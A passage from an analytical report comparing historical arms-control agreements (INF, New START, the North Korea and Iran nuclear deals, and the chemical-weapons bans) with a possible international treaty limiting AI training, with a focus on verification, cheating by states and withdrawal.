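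The AI equivalent would be an unratified compute ceiling that two governments observed as long as each believed the other was doing the same. They might manage this for years if satellites could count data centres. But counting buildings reveals little about training runs, and better algorithms would weaken a compute ceiling much faster than new technology weakened a limit on missile launchers.

### The INF Treaty

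The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A broader deal had failed at the Reykjavik summit because Reagan would not confine tests of space-based missile defences to the laboratory. Nanias (2026), in *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti*, a Slovak blog post on the summit's fortieth anniversary, says that the INF Treaty became possible only when the Soviet Union stopped tying it to the missile-defence dispute. Separating an agreement from another dispute can therefore rescue it. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

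Inspectors monitored compliance for the 13 years the treaty allowed, until 2001, so neither side had a right to inspections when the final dispute began.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. He said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Each kind of test looked lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

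Russia said that the missile's maximum range was 480 km. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers a launch canister, but American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not prove how far a missile would fly. Russia also charged that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, since warships fire cruise missiles from the same type of launcher. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the necessary software and equipment.

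The two governments had a commission for such disputes, but it never settled the facts. The United States was slow to share details that might expose its sources, and Russia cited the missing details as a reason to reject the charge. NATO members eventually endorsed the American accusation, whereas the Reagan administration had failed to win such support for its accusations about chemical weapons.

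The other problem was China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of missiles in the banned range. Russian leaders had complained since 2007 that their neighbours could have weapons that Russia could not, and President Trump mentioned China when he announced in October 2018 that he meant to leave. The United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended its own obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later, using a version of the launcher Russia had complained about. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying such missiles but abandoned it in August 2025.

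An AI agreement could easily run into the 9M729 problem, because a developer could split a forbidden project into several training runs, each below the compute ceiling, and combine the results. The argument over the Romanian launchers would also recur, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, which may differ only in the software.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify in two ways. Radar can measure a missile's range in flight, whereas tests of AI systems are far less reliable. The INF Treaty also banned a whole category of missiles, so finding a single one would have proved a violation, but a ceiling on training allows smaller projects, and inspectors would have to work out how large each one was.

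### New START: inspections ended before the limits did

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and notices when weapons moved. Verification broke down in stages, while the numerical limits remained.

| Date | What stopped | What continued |
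|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Inspections, because of the pandemic | Data exchanges, notices, limits |
| August 2022 | Russia refused to let inspections restart | Data exchanges, notices, limits |
| February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation, ending its data exchanges and treaty notices | Both sides' pledges to observe the limits |
| June 2023 | The United States stopped sending Russia most treaty notices | The same pledges |
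| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired | Conditional Russian statements of restraint |

The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that Putin justified suspending the treaty by saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Among these treaties, this is the clearest case of a state tying an arms agreement to a separate dispute. Neither state claimed the warhead limits themselves had become unacceptable.

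Russia also had a military motive for keeping inspectors out. Ukrainian drones had recently struck a Russian base for nuclear-capable bombers, and Putin accused the West of helping. He called it absurd for the Americans then to ask to inspect such sites. This is Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, which war makes much more severe. Even a government that wanted to keep the treaty separate from the war would have had this motive.

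The break soon spread to other exchanges. In March 2023, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information on its nuclear forces with the United States, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The foreign ministry said that it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In June, the United States offered to discuss future limits without conditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia refused to hold talks while the United States was arming Ukraine, insisting on a link between arms control and the war that Washington had tried to avoid.

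The State Department later reported that it could not determine whether Russia was still under the warhead limit, though it saw no sign of a large increase. Silos and submarines could be counted from satellite images, but inspections had been the best way to check how many warheads each missile carried.

The repeated game helps explain why the limits outlasted the inspections. With the original payoffs, restraint could survive a detection lag of at most six quarters. But extra warheads are worth much less to a large nuclear power than the gain from cheating in that example. If the payoff from cheating is only 3.2 per quarter instead of 5, and nothing else changes, restraint can survive a lag of 22 quarters, or five and a half years. If a secret training run could bring a large advantage, limits on AI might not last long after inspections ended, so New START offers little reassurance.

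### Restraint since New START expired

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. This would have been a political promise without legal force, because the treaty allowed only one extension and the parties had used it in 2021. Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trump declined the offer, while Russian officials usually say he never answered it. Trump wanted a better treaty that included China.

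Russia changed its position within a week of the treaty's expiry. In.gr's *Η Ρωσία δηλώνει ότι θα τηρήσει τα όρια της λήξασας πυρηνικής συνθήκης* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry first said Russia was no longer bound. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. He also said there was reason to think the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them, but he did not say what the reason was.

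American and Russian negotiators had discussed nuclear limits in Abu Dhabi during talks on Ukraine, and the news site Axios reported a possible informal deal to observe the ceilings for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that he could hardly imagine an informal extension. On the day the last limits expired, the two governments did agree to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in late 2021.

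In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on the treaty's expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) doubt that numerical limits alone can restrain either side. The treaty defined a deployed weapon and explained how to count it, and without those rules a government can interpret a limit as it likes. They add that American submarines could return to port and leave with more warheads aboard, and Russia might never know. topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, a Russian translation of a yearly estimate by Hans Kristensen and colleagues, puts the American arsenal at about 1,770 deployed warheads, including some that New START did not count, and another 1,930 in storage. The United States could therefore increase its deployed force considerably without making new warheads.

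Russian statements grew more pessimistic over the summer. In July, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Washington had chosen an arms race after refusing to observe the main limits voluntarily, according to Ведомости's *Рябков* (2026). Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, said that the United States was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads, but was ready to load stored ones and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to Мамров's *Гатилов* (2026). The public evidence shows that Washington has refused to promise restraint, but not that it has decided to end it.

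On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and says that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It gives no date or format for the dialogue and contains no limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply, and that Trump said he and Xi favoured guardrails for AI.

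The same three states, with Britain and France, had already issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, in a longer statement that also promised to preserve existing arms-control agreements. Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints that statement in full. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement and suspended New START within 14 months of it. The Shenzhen declaration at least includes China in a promised three-way dialogue, although China still rejects talks on reducing its arsenal.

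On 5 December, barely two weeks after Shenzhen, Lavrov doubted that returning to the old limits would be useful. He said that Russia had to reassess the situation, including France's plans to extend its nuclear deterrent to other European countries (Коммерсантъ, *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*, 2026). The year that Putin originally offered ends in February 2027.

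The closest AI counterpart to New START would be a treaty that capped the size of training runs and let inspectors into data centres. During a war, a government might stop inspections but promise to keep to the cap, as Russia did with its warheads. Its rival would then know far less about its training runs than the United States can still learn about Russian missiles from satellites, and any model trained above the cap in the meantime would still exist after the government returned to the limits.

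### Did tension end these agreements?

| Agreement | Relations at the end | Main reasons it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Bad and worsening | Japanese politics and Japan's demand for equality |
| SALT II limits | Improving | American politics and alleged Soviet violations |
| ABM Treaty | Good | Missile threats from third countries, hopes for missile defence, American politics |
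| INF Treaty | Bad | The disputed missile and China's growing force |
| New START | Bad | The war ended verification; the fixed term and the dispute over China ended the limits |

Tension between states is a poor predictor of when a limit will end, but a better one of trouble with verification. Each inspection needs the consent of the state being inspected, so a hostile government can stop inspections without building a weapon. Satellites can monitor a state without its consent, which helped SALT survive the early 1980s. AI inspections would mostly depend on access granted by the inspected state, so a dispute could affect them almost at once.

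New technology mattered mainly when it made a banned weapon more attractive. Missile defence looked more practical in 2001 than in 1972, which gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty. A treaty limiting AI is likely to face this pressure much more often, because the value of a forbidden system may change from one year to the next.

Changes in the balance of power led both Japan and the United States to reject treaty limits. Japan wanted a naval treaty that matched its ambitions, and the United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia was too weak to do much in response. An AI agreement would face both problems if it fixed a ratio between two states whose chip industries were growing at different rates.

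States outside a treaty have caused difficulties even when its members kept their promises. The United States wants China in the next nuclear treaty. China refuses because it has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, adds that Russia has no military alliance with China, whereas the United States is allied with both Britain and France.

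A little algebra shows how hard these demands could be to reconcile. Suppose the United States insists on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. Let A, R and C stand for the American, Russian and Chinese totals, and E for the British and French total. Then

A ≥ R + C and R ≥ A + E.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling A and R gives 0 ≥ C + E, which is possible only if China, Britain and France have no warheads. Neither government has made its demand in exactly this form, but the closer they come to it, the less room there is for agreement. The same could happen with AI if the United States counted every other country's chips as a possible threat and China counted the chips of America's allies as American.

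Domestic politics helped end almost all of these agreements. Officers opposed to the naval ratio came to control Japanese policy, and critics of SALT and the ABM Treaty gained influence in Washington. In each case the opponents had argued against the limits for years before events gave them an opportunity. A foreign crisis may therefore threaten an agreement partly by strengthening people who already want to leave it.

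These cases probably overstate how well an AI treaty would hold. Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that states mostly limited weapons they could monitor without inspectors, so there is little evidence of how treaties limiting anything harder to observe would have fared. In most of these cases, the other side also had years to respond to a violation or withdrawal. The parties to an AI treaty might have only months, and they would have to decide how serious a violation was before they could agree on what had happened.

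## North Korea and Iran: withdrawal threats, inspections and attack

The great powers in those treaties could not easily force one another to do anything, but North Korea and Iran were far weaker than the states trying to limit their nuclear programmes. Both threatened to leave the NPT to apply pressure. As members without nuclear weapons, they had to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it, a system called safeguards.

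### North Korea's notice of withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs. Satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, and the waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had actually separated.

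The IAEA demanded access to both sites in February 1993. North Korea called them military sites and refused. On 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT, accusing the agency of bias and objecting to a large American and South Korean military exercise. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" it for as long as it considered necessary. In return, the United States gave an assurance against the threat or use of force and agreed to further talks.

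North Korea's threat to withdraw gained it the direct negotiations it wanted with the United States, and the waste sites stayed closed. But other governments now had to assume that it might leave at any time. They also couldn't tell whether the original threat had been a bluff, which is the difficulty in the bargaining model described earlier.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history, and that evidence was permanently lost. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and North Korea could have separated it within months. The Pentagon prepared a plan to strike the Yongbyon nuclear complex. American commanders estimated that a full war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. The Clinton administration first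 sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. On 16 June, while White House officials were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, would freeze the programme.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. It was a political agreement, not a treaty.

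| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring | It did so until December 2002 |
| North Korea accepts full inspections before it receives key reactor parts | Construction never got that far |
| North Korea takes steps to carry out a 1992 accord with South Korea that barred uranium enrichment | It secretly acquired enrichment technology, with help from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan |
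| The United States arranges two power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| The United States supplies 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | It supplied the oil until late 2002, often behind schedule |
| Both sides move towards normal relations | Washington eased sanctions substantially only in 2000, and the two never exchanged ambassadors |

American critics say that North Korea took the oil and cheated. North Korea says that the United States never meant to keep its side, and some American officials did expect the regime to collapse before the reactors were finished. The dates don't settle the argument. North Korea seems to have sought enrichment technology before George W. Bush took office in 2001, so his hostility cannot explain why it started, but the reactors were already years late by then.

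Bush's officials distrusted the agreement they had inherited. In October 2002 they said that North Korean diplomats had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, and by the end of December North Korea had expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, separated plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

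In 2002 North Korea's enrichment programme was probably years from producing a bomb, while the freeze was holding back enough plutonium for about five bombs. Ending the oil shipments to punish the enrichment therefore exposed the United States to a more immediate danger than the enrichment itself. Supporters of the decision answer that continued shipments would have rewarded cheating. Iklé's question about what to do after detecting a violation had no good answer here, because the only punishment available was to stop carrying out the agreement.

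### Whether North Korea has left the treaty

North Korea said in 2003 that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already used all but one day of the notice it gave and then suspended in 1993. The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice. Other states could argue that North Korea had cancelled the first notice and needed to give three months' notice again. On that reading, it could not have left before April 2003.

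North Korea's reasons for withdrawing are also in dispute. In 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, the NPT's depositaries, questioned whether its complaints were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The treaty gives nobody the power to decide whether they were. According to Finke, the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. But after the 2006 test, the Security Council demanded both that North Korea retract its "announcement" of withdrawal, which suggests it was still a member, and that it "return" to the treaty, which suggests it had left.

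The other parties have avoided ruling on whether North Korea has left the treaty. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table. Accepting the exit would confirm that a state can break the treaty, acquire what it needs for a bomb and then leave, while rejecting it would mean that the treaty has a member openly building nuclear weapons. North Korea's behaviour better fits Evans's view that a state which gives inadequate notice has probably still left, but the dispute has had little effect on its weapons programme.

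### The 2015 deal with Iran

An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002, and the UN imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. For ten years it would run about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could monitor its enrichment plants, centrifuge workshops and uranium mills. A Security Council resolution (reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) asked the IAEA to verify these commitments for as long as they lasted.

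The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a usable weapon would take longer, perhaps months or more than a year. Most of the figures below come from American officials.

| Period | State of Iran's programme | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | About 19,000 centrifuges installed | Two to three months |
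| 2016 to mid-2019 | Within the deal's limits | About a year |
| Late 2020 | About 12 times the permitted stock | Three to four months |
| Early 2023 | Enrichment to 60% | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | A larger stock at 60% | Probably less than a week |
| Since June 2025 | Damaged plants, unverified stock | No reliable estimate |

President Trump left the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. According to Wasil and colleagues, his administration objected that the deal did too little to restrict the nuclear programme and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. None of these complaints was that Iran had broken a limit. The new American government judged the deal differently from the government that had made it. The deal was a political commitment, which a president could end without Congress.

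### Breaking the deal one step at a time

Iran kept to the limits for a year while European governments looked for ways around the American sanctions. In May 2019 it began to abandon its commitments one by one, usually about two months apart. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and then on enrichment, and later resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant under a mountain. It argued that the deal let a party stop meeting its commitments if the others failed to meet theirs, and said it would reverse each step if it got its sanctions relief.

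Iran used pressure more carefully than North Korea had with its withdrawal notice. Each step was public and fairly small, so it gave the other governments something to bargain over without forcing them to treat the deal as dead. Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to restoring the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later US president would leave it again, and President Biden couldn't give one.

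The steps were also less reversible than Iran claimed. Its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges and would keep that knowledge, so American officials expected in 2022 that a restored deal would leave a breakout time well under a year. In early 2021, Iran stopped allowing many of the deal's checks, and in June 2022 it removed the deal's monitoring equipment. The IAEA (2025) says it will never be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges and parts Iran made after that.

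The steps were also unequal in size. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% already takes about 70% of the work of reaching weapons grade (about 90%), and enriching it to 60% takes roughly 99%. So when Iran reached 60% in April 2021, a step that could serve as a bargaining move also left it with very little work to do before it had weapons-grade uranium.

The 2015 deal contained an unusual punishment called snapback. If a party complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not protect it. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the step invalid. Snapback could work only once, so when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council again in September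 2026, a Russian or Chinese veto could block any penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### The strikes and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The inspectors never saw the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

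Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The two sides still agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections might resume. When the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium stock on 20 November, Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also records that its director general, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much longer war. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

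Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The agency now cannot say how much exists or where it is, though it believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, as reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By the agency's measure, one bomb takes about 42 kg of such material, so the remaining stock could supply from just under five to ten bombs. Estimates of the damage to Iran's programme also varied. A leaked American intelligence assessment in June 2025 put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards put it at up to two years.

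In February 2026 the IAEA saw, in satellite images, regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the uranium. Iran might have been removing the uranium, protecting it or doing something unrelated. Inspectors could have checked the stock, but without them a government that feared the worst had little reason to assume an innocent explanation.

The war has not restored this knowledge. Three months of war produced no major change in the agency's overall assessment, according to Shafaq News. Grossi told the IAEA's board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In October he had said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear sites. Satellites, however, would show a rebuilt factory more readily than a few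 hidden containers. The agency now proposes "incremental steps" that could lead back to normal inspections (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, has said that Iran will not open the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and its conditions are met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

### Who was responsible

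Iran blames the attackers for the lost inspections. In a post quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*, Gharibabadi says the attackers disrupted verification and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. Iran's foreign ministry says the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

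The IAEA's own report dates its original finding of Iranian non-compliance to 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, a dispute that went back to 2019. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) misdates the finding to June 2026 and wrongly attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the bombing.

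Iran's complaint about access is stronger. Inspectors regularly visited its main enrichment plants until Israel attacked the plants. The United States and its European allies say no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) says the board spent more than a year giving Iran time to cooperate. Iran's envoy says that safe access to bombed sites is "materially impossible". That could explain a delay at the damaged plants, but inspectors also lost access to undamaged ones.

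Iran and many supporters of the 2015 deal trace the crisis to the American withdrawal, since Iran's breakout time had been about a year until then. The deal's opponents answer that its main limits would have expired anyway, leaving Iran free to expand. They also say that power stations don't need uranium enriched to 60%. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel said three months later that Iran was close to having one. Since the strikes, outsiders have had even less evidence to judge by.

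### Iran's threat to leave

After the September 2026 referral, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal from the NPT. They cited its extraordinary-events clause and complained that membership had neither protected Iran's nuclear sites nor brought the promised benefits. They also said that inspections had helped enemies identify targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They gave no evidence, and the attackers had other sources of intelligence. Still, the fear that inspections expose targets is central to Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, and an attack on inspected sites makes that fear much more credible.

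Iran's government has not committed to either staying in the NPT or leaving it. A foreign ministry spokesman said in October that Iran would observe the treaty for as long as it was a member (quoted in Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). The secretary of Iran's national security council said that the country still had a policy against building nuclear weapons but might respond to threats by leaving the treaty (Al-Ahed News, *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). By 23 November, withdrawal bills were registered in parliament and a lawmaker said there was the will to pass them (the Russian magazine Профиль, 2026).

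Threatening to withdraw gives Iran something to trade, but actually withdrawing would be dangerous. Iran would have to give three months' notice while at war with two states that could treat the notice as a sign that it had decided to build a bomb. North Korea faced a similar danger in 1993, but it had artillery within range of Seoul. Iran also gains less from the threat than North Korea did, because it has already withheld most of the inspections it is supposed to allow as a member.

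### Weaker states and near-equals

These cases best fit an AI agreement that large powers use to restrain smaller ones. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap AI training and press a third country to accept inspectors. That country could try to win access to chips by threatening to leave, as North Korea won oil and reactors. If the two powers later quarrelled, one of them might protect it from punishment, as Russia and China now protect Iran.

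A threat to leave an AI treaty would work differently between the United States and China. The Agreed Framework and the 2015 deal did not limit American nuclear weapons, so an exit by North Korea or Iran did not free the United States to build more. If China left an AI treaty, the United States could resume its own training at once. Leaving would therefore hurt the departing state more, which might make the threat less believable, but it would also restart a race between the two leading powers. An attack would also be far riskier than the strikes on Iran. The closer parallel is 1994, when the United States held back from attacking North Korea even though North Korea could not have responded with a nuclear arsenal like China's.

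Breakout times would be much harder to estimate for AI. Physicists can calculate how many centrifuges it takes to enrich uranium from 60% to 90% in a given number of days, but nobody can calculate how much more training would make a model dangerous. Negotiators could not promise a year's warning with the confidence they had in 2015. A trained model would be even easier to hide from bombers than Iran's uranium, because a government can copy it onto storage devices, though the government would still need many chips to run it on a large scale.

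A change of government could end an AI agreement between equals as easily as it ended the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Negotiators can reduce the damage by making both sides' concessions equally easy to reverse. In 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia before it received most of its sanctions relief. An American president could later cancel that relief with a signature. China would take the same risk if it destroyed or exported its chips in return for looser export controls.

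## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines: secret breach, punishment and open exit

Enriching uranium requires large plants full of specialised machines, but a state can make mustard gas in an ordinary chemical works and grow anthrax in a vaccine factory, and almost any army can afford landmines. Many states have banned all three weapons anyway. Parties to the chemical and biological bans have cheated both secretly and openly, while several parties to the landmine ban have left it lawfully because of a threat from a state that never joined.

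### The Geneva Protocol

Germany launched the first large gas attack in April 1915, killing 1,100 Allied soldiers (Asadzade, 2024, *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*). After the war, governments considered limits on making, exporting and using gas, but agreed only to limit its use, for reasons traced in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025). In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, argued that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses.

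At a conference on the arms trade in 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Delegates objected that this would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. Russia was absent, and its neighbours worried about a rule that would bind them but not Russia. The conference therefore settled on a separate ban on using gas, which any state could join. An earlier gas ban had failed because it was part of a 1922 treaty that also regulated submarines, and France refused to ratify the treaty because of the submarine rules.

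The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare", and its parties agree to be bound "as between themselves" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*). Zanders explains that this makes it a contract, which no longer holds once one side breaks it. It also did not protect colonies, rebel groups or states that had not joined. Many governments added reservations saying they would no longer be bound towards a state if its forces or its allies' forces broke the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the treaty became a no-first-use agreement. States could keep stockpiles for retaliation, and nobody inspected them.

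### Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia

Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 20 September 1935. Italy, a party since 1928, invaded two weeks later. That December, after an Ethiopian offensive cut some of their supply lines, Italian forces began dropping gas from aircraft. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, explain that mustard gas was especially effective because it burns skin and most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and sandals or went barefoot. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, though Grip and Hart doubt anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

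Italy argued that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for war crimes, and accused Ethiopian troops of using expanding bullets and attacking non-combatants. The dates don't support this excuse. According to *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross during the war, Mussolini had already justified gas in October as a last resort to overcome resistance. He did not mention the enemy's methods until 28 December, six days after the first gas attack that Ethiopia itself listed.

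Foreign doctors and military observers reported the attacks at the time, but the International Committee of the Red Cross said nothing in public. In July 1936 its president said that it had not known the truth. The head of its secretariat had doubted that the attacks had happened, despite having access to first-hand reports from the field. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion but left out oil, and it lifted the sanctions that summer. Grip and Hart note that the League decided by consensus and that Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. In 1996 Italy officially admitted using the gas.

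### Restraint in the Second World War

Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had poison gas during the Second World War but did not use it against each other on a large scale in battle. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that most historians attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation, armies that were not ready for gas warfare, and a widespread abhorrence of gas that the Geneva Protocol reinforced.

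Fear of retaliation mattered. When Churchill asked in July 1944 for a study of using gas against Germany, his chiefs of staff advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany could not deliver many of its newest agents when the war began. Germany's early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials made gas a lower priority.

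Deterrence explains the Pacific war less well. The United States never used gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald think that it would have been very effective there and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation. Neither country had ratified the Protocol, so it did not legally bind them. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because disapproval of gas had kept them from adopting it as a normal weapon. They also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs.

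But the norm did not protect Ethiopia, or China, where Japan used gas against an army that could not respond with gas of its own. A statistical study by Kovačević and colleagues found that a norm explained the decline of chemical warfare better than deterrence did, but *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* objects that the study presented some of the data and the competing explanations inaccurately, so the question remains open. The wartime cases suggest that restraint was strongest where states faced both disapproval and the threat of retaliation.

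### Iraq's use against Iran

Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran escalated in the second half of 1983, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. The UN sent its first investigators in March 1984, and they and later teams confirmed the attacks. In March 1986 the Security Council named Iraqi forces as the users and condemned a "clear violation" of the Protocol. It condemned Iraq's attacks again in May 1987 and noted injuries to Iranian civilians. Its resolution 612 of May 1988 described chemical attacks "on an even more intensive scale than before". Resolution 620, adopted that August, a few days after the ceasefire, recorded that attacks on Iranians had become even more frequent.

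Investigators had established who was responsible, but the Council imposed no penalty. The United States gave Iraq intelligence because it feared an Iranian victory, and France and the Soviet Union sold Iraq arms. In March 1988 a chemical attack killed thousands in the Kurdish town of Halabja, and American officials blamed Iran. The Trench says such disinformation helped justify continued support for Iraq.

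Iran began developing its own chemical weapons. Eisenstadt, writing for the Washington Institute, says Iranian officials threatened to respond in kind as this capability grew, but that there is no definitive proof Iran used chemical weapons in combat. When other states do not punish a violation, the victim has a strong reason to acquire the forbidden weapon itself.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

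The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so they give up the right to retaliate in kind. Because some toxic chemicals also have civilian uses, negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is lawful when a factory uses it to make plastics, but it is a weapon if a state keeps it to poison people.

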